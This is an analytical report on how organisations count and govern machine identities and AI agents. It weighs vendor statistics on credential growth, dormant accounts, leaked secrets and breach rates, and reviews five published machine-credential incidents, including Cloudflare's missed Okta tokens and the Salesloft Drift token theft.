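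Counts also depend on timing, because software often runs only briefly. Sysdig found that 60% of containers live for a minute or less. If the billing job receives a new workload identity every night, a scan at noon finds none, an inventory of job definitions finds one, and a log of all identities issued over a year contains 365. A job that starts every minute would add more than half a million entries to that log. All of these counts are correct, but a reviewer can make a meaningful decision only about the job definition.

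AI agents make the problem worse because it is unclear where one agent ends and another begins. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), a legal article about who answers for harm done by AI, describes a hypothetical household agent that starts seventeen copies of itself to improve an internet connection. These could be counted as one agent or eighteen, and the copies disappear when the work is finished. A company's dispute agent could similarly run as forty instances on a busy afternoon, all with the same configuration and service account. A count of instances would then be forty times higher, although the access to be reviewed would be the same.

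Agents that use a person's login don't appear in the count. In Baron's survey, 31% of respondents let agents act under a human user's identity, so many agents could be missing. Agents on employees' own computers are especially easy to miss. Microsoft (2026) announced in May that its security tools would list such agents on Windows devices, starting with OpenClaw and later adding coding agents such as Claude Code.

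Finally, the customers of these companies are not typical. Cabra argues that Entro's customers already take machine identities seriously, so other companies probably have more accounts with excessive privileges. That is reasonable, but other companies may well have fewer machine identities per employee, because a company with 200 per employee has more reason to buy Entro's product than a company with five.

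### Counting agents alone

Microsoft's *80% of Fortune 500 use active AI Agents* (2026) draws on usage data from two Microsoft tools for building agents with little or no programming. More than 80% of the Fortune 500 had an active agent in the last 28 days of November 2025. An agent counted as active if it was in production and had interacted with a user or run by itself at least once in those 28 days. A company with one agent that answered one question therefore counts the same as a company with ten thousand agents in regular use. The data leave out agents built with other tools, so the true share could be higher.

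Tens of millions of agents appeared in Microsoft's Agent 365 registry within two months, according to CalcSnippets, a website that relayed the company's figures in March 2026. *Microsoft Q3 FY26 earnings*, a summary of the company's quarterly results, attributes them to tens of thousands of companies. That is roughly a thousand agents per company, although "tens of" is vague enough to allow a few hundred or several thousand. Many of the agents could have existed before they were registered, so the two months show only how quickly customers connected them to the new registry.

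Microsoft's figures for its own staff are more informative because they include activity. The company could see more than 500,000 agents internally, and these produced about 65,000 responses a day over 28 days. The average was

65,000 × 28 ÷ 500,000 ≈ 3.6 responses per agent in four weeks.

Most of these agents must have been idle most of the time, and if a few popular ones gave most of the responses, many may have done nothing. Idle agents produce few approval prompts, but each may still have standing access that someone has to review.

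BeyondTrust (2026), which sells software for controlling privileged access, found well over 1,000 agents at some organisations, many of them unknown to the security team. This is consistent with the average from Microsoft's registry, but BeyondTrust did not publish how many organisations it examined or how many agents a typical one had.

### Unused accounts and old keys

An access review should catch accounts that nobody uses any more. Veza found about 3.8 million dormant accounts, which it defined as those with no activity for at least 90 days. They made up 38% of all users in its customers' login directories, and their number nearly doubled within a year. Another 824,000 accounts, or 8%, were orphaned, with no owner listed in the personnel system, and this number rose by about 40%.

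These figures are often quoted as facts about machine identities, but login directories mainly hold people's accounts. The definition of "orphaned" can also misclassify machine accounts. A service account has no personnel record of its own, so a tool that looks for one may class the account as orphaned even if an engineer maintains it every week. The 90-day limit would also flag a program that runs only for year-end accounting. Some of Veza's dormant and orphaned accounts are therefore probably legitimate, though it is unlikely that most of the 3.8 million are.

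In Veza's data, 78,000 former employees still had active credentials. If companies fail to revoke access for this many people when the personnel system records each departure, they are unlikely to do better with service accounts.

Credential age is easier to measure because cloud platforms record when each key was created. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) covers thousands of organisations that use Datadog's monitoring software. It counts how many accounts with active access keys, which are long-lived secrets for cloud platforms, have a key more than three years old.

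| Type of account | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services (AWS) users | 20% | 30% |
| Google Cloud service accounts | about 17% | 29% |
| Microsoft Entra applications | – | about 13%, down from about 17% in 2024 |

If a key has worked since 2023, anyone who stole a copy in that time can still use it. But the share of keys that are old can rise even when their number doesn't. If a company has 100 keys, 20 of them old, and removes 33 newer ones, the share of old keys rises from 20% to about 30%. Something like this may be happening on AWS. Among organisations that deploy software there through GitHub Actions, a popular automation service, the share relying only on short-lived credentials rose from 37% in 2024 to 54% in 2026.

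Microsoft's better result may partly reflect a larger supply of new keys, which makes the old ones a smaller share. Two-thirds of the Entra applications with keys had one created in the past year, compared with 43% of the AWS users. Only 5% of organisations using GitHub Actions on Azure relied entirely on short-lived credentials, though another 52% used them alongside long-lived ones. Google Cloud is further behind, with 65% of organisations there using only long-lived credentials, compared with 43% on Azure. On AWS and Google Cloud, companies are not removing old keys fast enough to bring the share of old keys down.

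Cabra reports that 7.5% of machine identities in the cloud are between five and ten years old, while a typical employee stays in a job for 3.9 years. The engineers who created many of these identities have probably left, taking with them the knowledge of what the identities are for. An identity's age isn't a problem in itself, since a billing job may be needed for decades. Cabra's finding that over 2% of active secrets are more than ten years old is more worrying, because a secret can be replaced while the identity stays.

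### Where the permissions are

The 2,188 machine identities that make up 0.01% of Veza's total hold 80% of all cloud permissions. Help Net Security reports that they control 80% of cloud resources, which is not quite the same. If Veza still had hundreds of customers, this is only a few identities per organisation. Stealing a credential for one of them would give a thief far more access than stealing one for an average service account, and a reviewer with limited time could start with these few.

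How extreme this concentration looks depends on what counts as a permission. An account that can read a storage area with a million files could be counted as having one permission for the whole area or a million, one for each file. Under the second method, the identity with access to the most files will dominate the total. Veza reported about 1,400 permissions per employee in 2024 and 96,000 per worker in 2025. Changes in people's jobs can't explain an almost 70-fold increase, so Veza's method seems to have changed or become more detailed.

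Cabra found a less extreme picture in Entro's data, where 5.5% of machine identities on AWS had administrator privileges. In a company with 10,000 such identities, 5.5% would be 550 administrators, while 0.01% would be a single identity. Both findings can be true, because large companies divide their cloud into many separate accounts, and an administrator of a small test account controls very little. But a company would have to decide which measure to use, since the first would give it 550 identities to review and the second only one.

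Cabra also reports that nearly 9% of machine identities on AWS had more access than they used. In Entro's previous report, the share with excessive privileges was 97%, according to Help Net Security's *The proliferation of non-human identities*. The 9% figure covers only AWS, but that alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Entro probably also changed its definition of excessive privileges, for instance by allowing a few unused permissions.

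The number of permissions is also a poor measure of possible damage. The billing agent might hold only two, to read payments and to issue refunds, and would never appear among the top 0.01%, but it could still pay out a great deal of money. Concentration is a good reason to check the most powerful identities first, but not a reason to ignore the rest.

### Which growth claims hold up

Entro offers the only year-on-year growth rate for machine identities that comes with a dataset of known size. Cabra gives an increase of 44%, while the ratio rose by 56%, from 92 to 144. If both figures describe the same companies, the number of humans changed by

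1.44 ÷ 1.56 ≈ 0.92,

a fall of 8%. Few companies dismissed staff on that scale, and an average fall of 8% across a whole customer base is unlikely. It is more plausible that Entro gained customers with unusually many machine identities, which would raise the ratio without any change at a single company. The starting point is uncertain too. Entro Security's *2025 State of Non-Human Identities and Secrets in Cybersecurity* (2025), its first report, combined data from customers with surveys and outside publications, and warned that the customer data might be biased.

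Larger growth figures are weaker evidence that machine identities are multiplying. Okta's *Businesses at Work 2026* (2026) reports that the number of centrally managed service accounts grew by 650% in a year. Okta sells the software that manages them, so the figure measures how many accounts customers brought under management, which is, if anything, good for oversight. A company with 100 centrally managed accounts that added 650 existing ones would show 650% growth without creating any new accounts.

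When the data security company Cyera launched a product for controlling AI agents, it claimed that machine identities at Fortune 500 companies had grown by 480% in six months. Compare the Cloud's *Cyera Launches Agent Guardian to Govern AI Agents* (2026) repeats the claim but gives no starting number or method. Growth of 480% would mean 5.8 times as many identities after six months and, at the same pace, almost 34 times as many after a year. Respondents to the Palo Alto Networks survey, whose forecast was itself high, expected growth of 77% in a year.

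BeyondTrust reports a 466.7% increase in agents within a year. Such high growth is believable because companies had few agents until recently, but the percentage doesn't show how many agents there are. An increase from 3 agents to 17 gives the same percentage as one from 3,000 to 17,000.

Repetition can also make these claims look better supported than they are. *Non-human identities are outnumbering humans. Can your controls keep up?* (Jarmolowicz, 2026) cites Palo Alto Networks for a rise from 82 to 109 machine identities per human, then CyberArk for "more than 80-to-1", and attributes the difference to methodology. Both sources draw on the same yearly survey, so the second adds no independent evidence.

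Entro measured growth in the number of machine identities, and three-quarters of the organisations in the SANS survey also noticed it. Growth of tens of percent a year seems plausible, although Entro's figure of 44% could partly reflect new customers.

The evidence for a rising ratio of machines to humans is much weaker. Entro's ratio and the survey's both rose, but Sysdig's stayed at 35 and Veza's stayed at 17, though Veza may not have measured it again. The number of machine identities can grow quickly while the ratio stays constant if the number of human identities also grows, and the survey's respondents expected human identities to increase by 56%.

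Counts from running systems also support rapid growth in agents, but not the survey's figure of 79 agents per human. At that ratio, a company with Microsoft's 500,000 internal agents would have about 6,300 employees. Microsoft has many times more, and even if its count missed half of its agents, its ratio would still be far below the survey's average.

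## How often machine credentials figure in breaches

A company with 100,000 machine identities has more to review than one with 1,000, but that alone doesn't make a breach more likely. Breach records are the obvious place to look for a connection. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 breaches. Nearly a hundred organisations, including forensic firms, police forces and insurers, supplied the US telecoms company with cases from November 2024 to October 2025. An incident counts as a breach only if someone confirmed that data had reached an unauthorised party.

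Attackers first got in by exploiting a software flaw in 31% of these breaches and by abusing a credential in 13%. But credential abuse occurred at some point in 39% of them, more than any other method that Verizon compared. (All three figures leave out breaches that employees caused through mistakes or misuse of their access.)

### First steps and later ones

Suppose an attacker exploits a flaw in a company's web server, finds the billing job's API key in a configuration file there, and uses the key to copy payment records. This breach counts toward the 31%, because the flaw came first, and also toward the 39%. It does not count toward the 13%, even though the attacker could not have reached the payment records without the key.

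The 39% includes breaches that began with a credential, so in about 26% of breaches, or two-thirds of those with credential abuse, the attacker used credentials only after getting in some other way. The Center for Internet Security, which contributes data to Verizon, highlights in *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026) that in 83% of cases where intruders gained additional privileges, they did not exploit a software flaw to do so.

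Machine credentials probably matter most at this later stage, because software keeps them on the machines that attackers break into. GitGuardian's *Initial Access Changed, the Attack Path Did Not* describes intruders searching program settings, build logs and stored tokens for credentials that still work. GitGuardian sells software that finds leaked secrets, so it has an interest in this account, but it also has some data. After a worm spread through software packages in late 2025, GitGuardian found 33,185 different secrets on 6,943 compromised machines, almost five per machine. More than half of the machines were automated build systems, not personal computers.

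The share of breaches that began with credential abuse fell from 22% to 13% in a year, partly because Verizon changed its method. It began to separately track pretexting, in which an attacker uses a false identity to talk someone into granting access. Without that change, the share would have been 16%. Verizon also collected more data in bulk from large extortion and espionage campaigns. If many of those campaigns each exploited a single software flaw at hundreds of companies, they would have raised the share of breaches that began with software flaws and lowered all the other shares.

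### Machine or human?

None of these percentages separates machine credentials from human ones. An accountant's stolen password and the billing job's stolen API key both count as credential abuse. The share of breaches involving a machine credential could therefore be anywhere from almost nothing to 39%. Verizon also reports that attackers used stolen credentials in 36% of all breaches, but that figure doesn't separate the two kinds either.

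Verizon traces "a good number" of the cloud incidents at suppliers that made the news in 2025 to weak authentication or to users and service accounts with too much access, but it doesn't give a count. It sensibly advises companies to pay special attention to machine accounts because AI agents will probably use them.

Sales of stolen access offer some indirect evidence. Criminals known as initial access brokers break into companies and sell the access to others. In Verizon's sample of their offers, 44% were for access to virtual private networks, and remote desktop tools were close behind. Employees use both to log in from home, so the brokers probably deal mostly in human logins. Ordinary accounts typically sold for about $700 and administrator accounts for about $1,300.

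Verizon's figures on suppliers, by contrast, suggest that machine credentials could figure in many breaches. Suppliers played a part in 48% of breaches, up from 30% a year earlier, and companies often connect to their suppliers through tokens and service accounts. But Verizon also counts flaws in a supplier's software as supplier involvement, so many of these breaches may have involved no credential.

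The report found a "human element" in 62% of breaches, but this figure does not show how often machine credentials were involved. A chart from the 2025 edition, reproduced by DomainTools, a company that sells data on internet domains, shows credential abuse as the largest component of that category. If Verizon still counts this way, a breach that began with a stolen service account key could count as human, so the remaining 38% is not an upper limit on the role of machine identities.

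### Ninety per cent or seventy-one?

Companies themselves reported much higher figures. In the Palo Alto Networks survey, 90% said they had had an identity-related breach within a year, as did 71% of 5,000 in Sophos' *The State of Identity Security 2026* (2026). Vanson Bourne ran both surveys within a few months of each other, so a difference between research firms can't explain the gap between the two results.

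The mix of countries and industries can't easily explain the difference either. In the Sophos survey, the worst-hit industry, energy and utilities, had a rate of 80%. Country rates ranged from 63% in Germany to 89% in Switzerland, so even a survey of Swiss companies alone would have fallen just short of 90%. Company size may explain some of the difference, since Sophos included only organisations with 100 to 5,000 employees, and larger ones have more accounts to attack.

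Differing definitions of a breach could easily account for the rest. Suppose an employee types her password into a fake login page, but the thief can't get past the code on her phone. One manager would call this an identity-related breach and another a failed attack. Respondents may also disagree about whose identities count. Sophos includes customers among the identities a company manages, and a large retailer that counts hijacked customer accounts will have a breach every year.

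Most respondents to the Sophos survey evidently used a broad definition. Of the organisations that reported a breach, 85% said they had stopped their most serious attack before it did any damage. The same answers therefore give very different breach rates:

| What counts as a breach | Share of the 5,000 organisations |
|---|---|
| Any identity-related breach, including possible ones that went unnoticed | 77% |
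| Any identity-related breach the respondent knew of | 71% |
| The most serious attack did damage | 10% |
| The most serious attack did damage and led to data theft | 5% |

The last row is closest to the definition in the Verizon report. Figures within one survey range from 5% to 77%, a far wider spread than the gap between 71% and 90%, so the companies in the two surveys could have had much the same experience.

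Sophos also reports that 67% of the incidents its own investigators handled in 2025 were "rooted in identity-related attacks". In Verizon's data, credential abuse, phishing and pretexting together were the first step in 35% of breaches. Sophos's figure may be higher because its investigators had unusual customers, but "rooted in" is also a looser test than being the first step.

### Machine identities as a cause

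Unlike Verizon, Sophos asked about machine identities, and its summary attributes 41% of identity breaches to weak management of these identities. Sophos put the question only to the 510 organisations whose most serious attack had done damage, so the 41% represents 207 organisations, or about 4% of everyone surveyed.

Respondents could choose several causes and chose two on average. Weak management of machine identities came just behind employees being tricked into giving away credentials (43%) and just ahead of weak management of employees' identities (39%). The machine option covered API keys stored in code, credentials that never change and orphaned service accounts. If investigators looking into a phishing attack found dozens of forgotten service accounts, the security manager could reasonably tick this option even if the attacker never used any of them. Sophos later describes the 207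 cases as breaches involving machine identities, but the survey answers don't establish that.

Of the 207 organisations, 24% rotated or audited their machine identities at least weekly, compared with 34% of all respondents. The difference is too large to be chance, and it fits the idea that neglect leads to breaches. But respondents who blame a breach on neglected accounts are unlikely to say in the next answer that they look after those accounts well, so the difference may partly reflect respondents keeping their answers consistent.

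"Rotate or audit" is also an easy standard to meet. About 72% of organisations told Sophos that they did one or the other at least quarterly, while only 8% of those in the SANS survey rotated more than three-quarters of their machine credentials each quarter. A company that reviews its list of service accounts every three months and changes nothing would count towards the Sophos figure but not the SANS one.

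Sophos goes too far when it writes that compromised machine identities "radically escalate" the financial consequences. The 207 organisations spent $1.78 million on average to recover, 9% more than the average for all 510. Such averages vary widely because a few companies have very large bills. In the same survey, companies with 251 to 500 employees reported an average of $1.98 million, nearly twice the $1.01 million for companies with 501 to 1,000. The 9% difference is weak evidence that compromised machine identities make breaches more expensive, just as the gap between company sizes is weak evidence that growing past 500 employees halves the cost.

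The evidence that these attacks have different results is somewhat better. Of the 207, 57% suffered some form of financial theft, compared with 47% of all 510. The difference is plausible if programs like the billing job can move money without a person present, though Sophos doesn't show that attackers used the accounts of such programs.

The headline figures in IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) provide little information about machine credentials. The average breach cost $4.99 million, 12% more than a year earlier. This is three times the Sophos average, partly because IBM includes lost business as well as the cost of detecting and dealing with the breach. AI-driven attacks rose by 56%, led by deepfake impersonations and malware that uses AI. The criminals supplied the AI in these attacks, so the increase does not measure how often companies' own agents lost or misused their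 credentials. IBM advises companies to limit agents' permissions tightly, enforce the limits while the agents run and make a person accountable for each agent's actions.

### Secrets on public display

Leaked secrets are more direct evidence about machine credentials, because most secrets in code are there for software to use. GitGuardian scans GitHub, a website where developers store and share code. It found 28.65 million new secrets in public commits (saved changes to code) in 2025, 34% more than the year before. That was the largest annual increase the company has recorded.

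The number of public commits rose even faster, by 43%, to about 1.94 billion. The leak rate was therefore

28.65 million ÷ 1,940 million ≈ 14.8 secrets per 1,000 commits,

down from about 15.8 the year before. Developers leaked more secrets because they wrote more code, and the average commit was slightly safer than before.

Commits written with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had a leak rate of 3.2%, compared with 1.5% for all public commits. The 1.5% matches the 14.8 secrets per 1,000 commits, so GitGuardian seems to count secrets per commit, not the share of commits that contain one. On that measure, a commit that adds a file with ten keys counts ten times. If Claude Code produces larger commits than people do, its rate would be higher even with the same number of secrets per line of code.

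Claude Code users may also differ from other developers. Many could be beginners, or building applications that connect to AI services and so need more keys. GitGuardian cautions that a developer still decides what to publish and can override a warning. The doubled rate is a good reason to scan such commits before they are published, but it doesn't show that the same developers would have leaked half as much without the tool.

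Leaked secrets for AI services rose by 81% to 1.28 million, still only about 4% of the total. GitGuardian also found 24,008 different secrets in configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to tools such as databases. Setup instructions for these connections often include putting the key directly in the file.

Of those 24,008 secrets, GitGuardian confirmed that 2,117, or 8.8%, worked. The 28.65 million probably also include many that had already expired or never gave access to anything important. But an unconfirmed secret may still work, since scanners can't test every kind automatically. According to GitGuardian, companies that rank leaks only by whether a scanner can confirm them will miss 46% of the critical ones.

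Private code repositories are about six times as likely as public ones to contain secrets, and 28% of the incidents began outside code, in places such as chat messages and support tickets. An engineer rushing to fix an outage, for example, may paste a password into a chat and not think about it again.

### Why leaked keys keep working

In January 2026 GitGuardian retested secrets that it had confirmed as valid in 2022, and more than 64% still worked, down from nearly 70% a year earlier. Owners had therefore disabled fewer than one in ten of the remaining secrets in twelve months. At that pace, it would take another seven or eight years to halve the number that still work.

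Some owners may never have learned of the leak, and some of the keys may only give access to abandoned test projects. The sample also leaves out the most careful owners, who cancelled their leaked keys before anyone could test them. Even so, a key that has been public for more than three years is an easy target, and many owners must have had a chance to deal with the leak.

The owner has to cancel the key at the service that issued it. Deleting it from the code doesn't help, because it remains in the project's history and anyone may have made a copy. According to GitGuardian, cancellation often stalls because nobody is sure who owns the key and staff are afraid of breaking something. SANS respondents also reported this fear. An engineer would be blamed for an outage she caused by cancelling the key, but if a thief used it a year later, few people would remember that she could have prevented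 it.

Verizon's data on cloud systems run by suppliers fit this explanation. Half of the cases of missing or faulty multi-factor authentication disappeared within about a month, but it took almost eight months for half of the cases of weak passwords and excessive permissions to disappear. People generally agree that administrators should have a second login check, so turning it on needs little investigation. Removing permissions is harder, and Verizon considers it almost impossible to make informed decisions about them in the time that staff normally have. Access reviews require staff to make hundreds of these decisions at a time.

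### The missing rate

To turn growth in machine identities into growth in risk, one would need to know how often a machine identity leads to a breach. The expected number of such breaches in a year is

number of machine identities × breaches per identity per year.

Entro and other vendors have estimated the number of machine identities, but there is no reliable figure for the average risk of a breach through each one. If Entro's customers did add 44% more machine identities in a year and the new ones were as risky as the old, breaches through them would also rise by 44%. But if most of the new ones were workload identities that lasted a few minutes and could do very little, the average risk could easily fall by 31%, which would cancel the growth. Agents with broad access to email and payments could just as well raise the average.

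Verizon's percentages can't fill the gap, because they describe only organisations that had a breach. Tony Martin-Vegue, a risk specialist who wrote an appendix to Verizon's report, warns that finding ransomware in 48% of breaches doesn't mean an organisation has a 48% chance of being hit by it. The data exclude failed attacks and those the victim never noticed.

The share of breaches that begin with credential abuse can fall even as their number rises. If credential abuse opens 22 of 100 breaches one year and 32 of 200 the next, its share falls from 22% to 16%, but the number of such breaches rises by 45%. The decline in the share Verizon reports therefore doesn't show that credentials became safer while machine identities multiplied.

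A rough calculation shows how much depends on the missing numbers. Take the 207 organisations in the Sophos survey that blamed weak management of machine identities, about 4.1% of the total, and assume that each had one breach through a machine identity that year. With the 5,330 service accounts that Sysdig found at a typical customer, the yearly rate would be

0.041 ÷ 5,330 ≈ 1 in 130,000.

With 109 machine identities for each of 1,000 employees, it would be

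0.041 ÷ 109,000 ≈ 1 in 2.6 million.

The second rate is one-twentieth of the first, though both use the same breaches. Neither is a usable estimate because the breaches and the identities come from different companies, and many of the 207 attackers may not have used a machine identity.

Even a correct average would be of limited use to a reviewer, who needs to know which accounts to check first. It would give the same risk, 1 in 130,000, to an account that can read one test database and one that can issue refunds. A useful rate would distinguish accounts by what they can do and how long their credentials last. Calculating it would require investigators to record whose credential the attacker used, and companies with and without breaches to report how many identities of each kind they had.

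## What went wrong in five machine-credential incidents

Breach statistics rarely show whose credential an attacker used, but victims and investigators sometimes publish that detail, with dates, for individual incidents. Between 2023 and 2026, attackers used or stole machine credentials at Cloudflare, Microsoft, and hundreds of companies that used a chatbot called Drift, and in two attacks on npm, a public registry of JavaScript software.

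The same questions apply to each incident. Did the identity have a known owner, and was it in an inventory? Was its access standing, and wider than it needed? How long did the exposure last, and who noticed it? The answers help show whether an access review would have stopped the attacker. This analysis assumes that the reviewer has a complete list of accounts, finds out what each one is for and removes any access it doesn't need. Most companies in the surveys could not do this, so the assumption favors reviews.

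### Four credentials that Cloudflare missed

Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites, runs its employees' logins through Okta. In October 2023 an attacker got into Okta's customer support system and found a session token in a Cloudflare employee's support ticket. A session token is the credential that keeps a user logged in, and the attacker used this one to enter Cloudflare's systems on 18 October. Cloudflare's staff noticed the intrusion more than a day before Okta warned them. *How Cloudflare mitigated yet another Okta compromise* (Zaman, Ferreira and colleagues, 2023), published the same week, reported that the company had contained the incident.

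But the attacker had also obtained credentials that software used. Okta told its customers on 19 October to rotate their credentials, according to CRN's *Cloudflare Discloses ‘Limited’ Impact From Okta Breach*, and Cloudflare meant to replace all the leaked ones. Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas admit in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* that the company missed four out of thousands. One was a token for Moveworks, an outside service, and it gave remote access to the system behind Cloudflare's internal wiki and bug tracker. The other three were for service accounts. Smartsheet, another outside product, used an account with administrator rights over the bug tracker. The second account could read source code, and the third gave access to a cloud environment that held no customer data.

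Cloudflare's staff had left the four credentials in place because they thought nothing was using them. That is a poor reason to keep a credential, because cancelling an unused one is harmless, and if something does break, the company learns that its records were wrong.

The attacker first tried the credentials on 14 November, 27 days after the Okta breach, and got into the wiki and bug tracker the next day. The attacker then created a user account that looked like an ordinary employee's, in case Cloudflare removed the Smartsheet account. Some of the tickets the attacker opened were about changing secrets and about Cloudflare's response to the Okta breach. On 23 November at 15:58, the attacker added the Smartsheet account to an administrators' group. This set off an automated alert two minutes later, and Cloudflare's staff disabled the account at 16:35.

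The damage was small for eight days of access. The attacker opened 36 of about two million tickets and 202 of 194,100 wiki pages. They also viewed 120 of 11,904 code repositories, and Cloudflare treated 76 of those 120 as stolen. The attacker tried to log in to Okta and to Cloudflare's customer dashboard but failed. CrowdStrike, the security company Cloudflare hired to check its findings, found nothing Cloudflare had missed.

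When Cloudflare replaced the credentials that had leaked through Okta, it missed four. It gives the total only as "thousands". If that means at least 2,000, it missed at most 0.2%. Accounts of this incident often use the wrong total. Cloud Security Alliance's *Cloudflare Hacked Following Okta Compromise* describes the mistake as missing 4 out of more than 5,000 credentials, but Cloudflare replaced those 5,000 later, when it changed every credential in its production systems after the November intrusion. The two sets may overlap, but 4 in 5,000 is not the error rate of either round.

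Even such a low error rate is not good enough, because an attacker needs only one working credential. Suppose Cloudflare had 3,000 credentials to replace and a 0.1% chance of missing each one, independently of the rest. The chance of missing none would be

0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.05.

A 95% chance of missing none would require an error rate of about 1 in 58,000, which people working through a list by hand in an emergency are unlikely to achieve. But the four actual errors weren't independent. They all came from the same wrong belief, so checking the list twice with the same records might have repeated them.

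An access review would probably have come too late to catch the leaked credentials, since a quarterly review has about a 30% chance of falling within any given 27 days. An earlier review might have found that Smartsheet didn't need administrator rights, or that the account was in use after all. The Center for Internet Security's 45-day inactivity rule would not have caught the accounts that were in regular use. If a reviewer had rightly confirmed that Smartsheet needed its account, the stolen copy of the credential would still have worked.

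### Microsoft's old test application

At the end of the same month, an attacker got into Microsoft through a test system that no longer needed to be connected to anything important. Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard* (2024) attributes the attack to a group that the US and British governments identify with Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group tried a few common passwords on a limited number of accounts until it got into one. That account had no second login check and belonged to an old test tenant, a separate directory with its own users and applications.

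From there the attackers took over an old test application that had elevated access to Microsoft's corporate environment. They created more applications and used the old one to give the new ones access to employees' mailboxes. Microsoft (2024) disclosed in January that the attackers had read email from a very small percentage of corporate accounts, including those of senior leaders and of staff in its cybersecurity and legal departments. Its security team had detected the attack on 12 January, at least six weeks after it began, by examining logs of mailbox activity.

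In January, Microsoft had no evidence that the attackers had reached source code. By March, it had found that they had used information from the stolen email to get into some of its source code repositories and internal systems (Microsoft, 2024). The attackers were also trying secrets that customers and Microsoft had emailed each other. No review of service accounts would have listed the copies of those secrets in email.

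Still, this is the incident that an access review had the best chance of preventing. Microsoft now advises companies to look closely at privileges held by identities that are unknown, are no longer in use, or have access that doesn't suit their purpose. A test application with power over corporate email fails the last check, and a reviewer could see that without knowing much about the application. But the application would have to be on the reviewer's list, and a company that reviews only its production systems could easily leave out one set up for testing.

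It is unclear whether the application had an owner at the time. Microsoft writes that if "the same team" set up the tenant today, company policy would require the second login check. Microsoft could evidently identify the team afterwards, but that doesn't show that anyone was responsible for the application in 2023. A second login check on the test account would also have been a simpler remedy than a review, and would probably have stopped the attackers before they reached the application.

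Microsoft then removed 730,000 unused applications and 5.75 million inactive tenants by September 2024, according to *Securing our future* (2024), and later raised the tenant figure to 6.3 million. By July 2026, it had retired 1.4 million unused applications, according to *Securing our future* (2026). If that total includes the original 730,000, Microsoft retired about 670,000 more in 22 months. Some of these were probably new applications that had fallen out of use, so a single clean-up would not have been enough.

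Microsoft concluded from this work that security foundations last only when they are "continuously validated, not periodically audited". It sells tools for continuous checking, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but it also changed how it creates test tenants and now strictly limits their lifetime. The end date is the equivalent of an employee's departure, and nobody has to remember to look for old test tenants.

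### Drift and its customers' tokens

Drift is an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to potential buyers. Many customers connected it to Salesforce, where they keep records of sales and support requests. Each connection used an OAuth token, so Salesloft, the company that owns Drift, held tokens that gave access to hundreds of other companies' data. Attackers stole the tokens and used them directly, and no chatbot error was involved.

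The security firm Mandiant, which investigated the incident for Salesloft, dated the start of the intrusion to 22 March 2025. According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the attackers had access to the company's GitHub account from March to June and copied code from it. They later got into Drift's cloud environment and took customers' tokens. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) dates the theft of customer data to 8–18 August. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August.

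Cloudflare was among the victims again. The attackers logged in to its Salesforce account on 12 August, spent several days learning how the data was organised, and on 17 August copied the text of its support cases in just over three minutes (Cloudflare, 2025). Salesforce and Salesloft told Cloudflare about the breach on 23 August. Customers had pasted secrets into some of those cases, and Cloudflare found and replaced 104 of its own API tokens, none of which showed signs of misuse.

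A chatbot that passes on website enquiries probably does not need to export every support case, and a careful review might have reduced that permission. But Cloudflare was still using Drift, so a reviewer would have had no reason to remove the connection.

Zscaler, a security company, had stopped using Drift in July, before anyone knew of the attack, but its token still worked. In CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks*, Sam Curry, who runs Zscaler's information security, said the company had deliberately kept the token until the end of August to make sure that nothing still depended on it. Zscaler knew what the token was for and when it would end, so a reviewer in early August would probably have found the plan sensible and approved it.

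In 2023, Cloudflare assumed that its credentials were unused. Zscaler was more careful and waited to confirm that its token was unused, but both companies left credentials active that a thief could use. Zscaler could have disabled the token in July and restored it if anything broke. A strict reviewer might have insisted on that, despite the risk of an outage.

Zscaler had also checked the supplier. Curry said Salesloft had passed Zscaler's security questionnaire, and probably hundreds or thousands of others. A questionnaire records what a supplier reports about its own security, so it could not have revealed an intruder that Salesloft hadn't noticed.

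Okta also used Drift, and the attackers had its token too, but it lost nothing. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) explains that the company had set Salesforce to accept connections only from approved internet addresses. The attackers connected from somewhere else, so Salesforce refused the token without anyone at Okta having to suspect Drift or decide anything that day. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* reports that the company escaped again when attackers stole tokens from another supplier, Gainsight, starting in late October 2025.

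This is Okta's own account, and the company uses it to promote security standards that its products support. But the address restriction is a Salesforce feature, and the attackers' addresses in Okta's logs matched those that Google's investigators had published. To use the restriction, Okta first had to route its employees through a private network, and its security chief, David Bradbury, told CyberScoop that setting up such limits can take days or weeks of testing. Many suppliers don't offer the feature.

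Cloudflare responded by replacing the secrets for its connected services every week. In August, about four and a half days passed between the attackers' first login and the final theft, so a weekly change would have had roughly a 65% chance of falling in between. But the attackers could have worked faster, or taken the new token from Drift's systems if they still had access to them. Frequent rotation is therefore better at limiting the damage from old thefts than at protecting against an intruder who is still inside a supplier's systems.

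### The Shai-Hulud worm

In September 2025 a worm known as Shai-Hulud spread through npm, a service from which developers download ready-made pieces of software called packages. *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from CISA, the US government's cyber security agency, describes how the worm searched infected machines for credentials and posted them publicly on GitHub. If it found a developer's npm credential, it used that to publish infected versions of the developer's packages, which then infected other people's machines.

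CISA reported more than 500 compromised packages, as did GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025). GitHub runs npm and removed the packages. But SecurityWeek's *GitHub Boosting Security in Response to NPM Supply Chain Attacks* reports 195 packages with over 500 malicious versions in total. The larger figure is probably the number of versions, since the worm could publish several versions of the same package.

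GitGuardian's *Shai-Hulud* counted 278 secrets that the worm had made public, from 46 users, in about 34 hours. Of these, 188 came through workflows, the automated jobs that build and publish software on GitHub, and only 90 came from people's own computers. The attacker also received credentials through a separate address, so the number stolen may be higher.

Security Boulevard's *Shai-Hulud* (2025) reports that 139 of the leaked secrets, about half, were temporary GitHub tokens for automated jobs. Those would expire on their own, but the others required an owner to act. CISA advised organisations to replace all developer credentials immediately. Cloudflare had almost completed the same kind of task in 2023.

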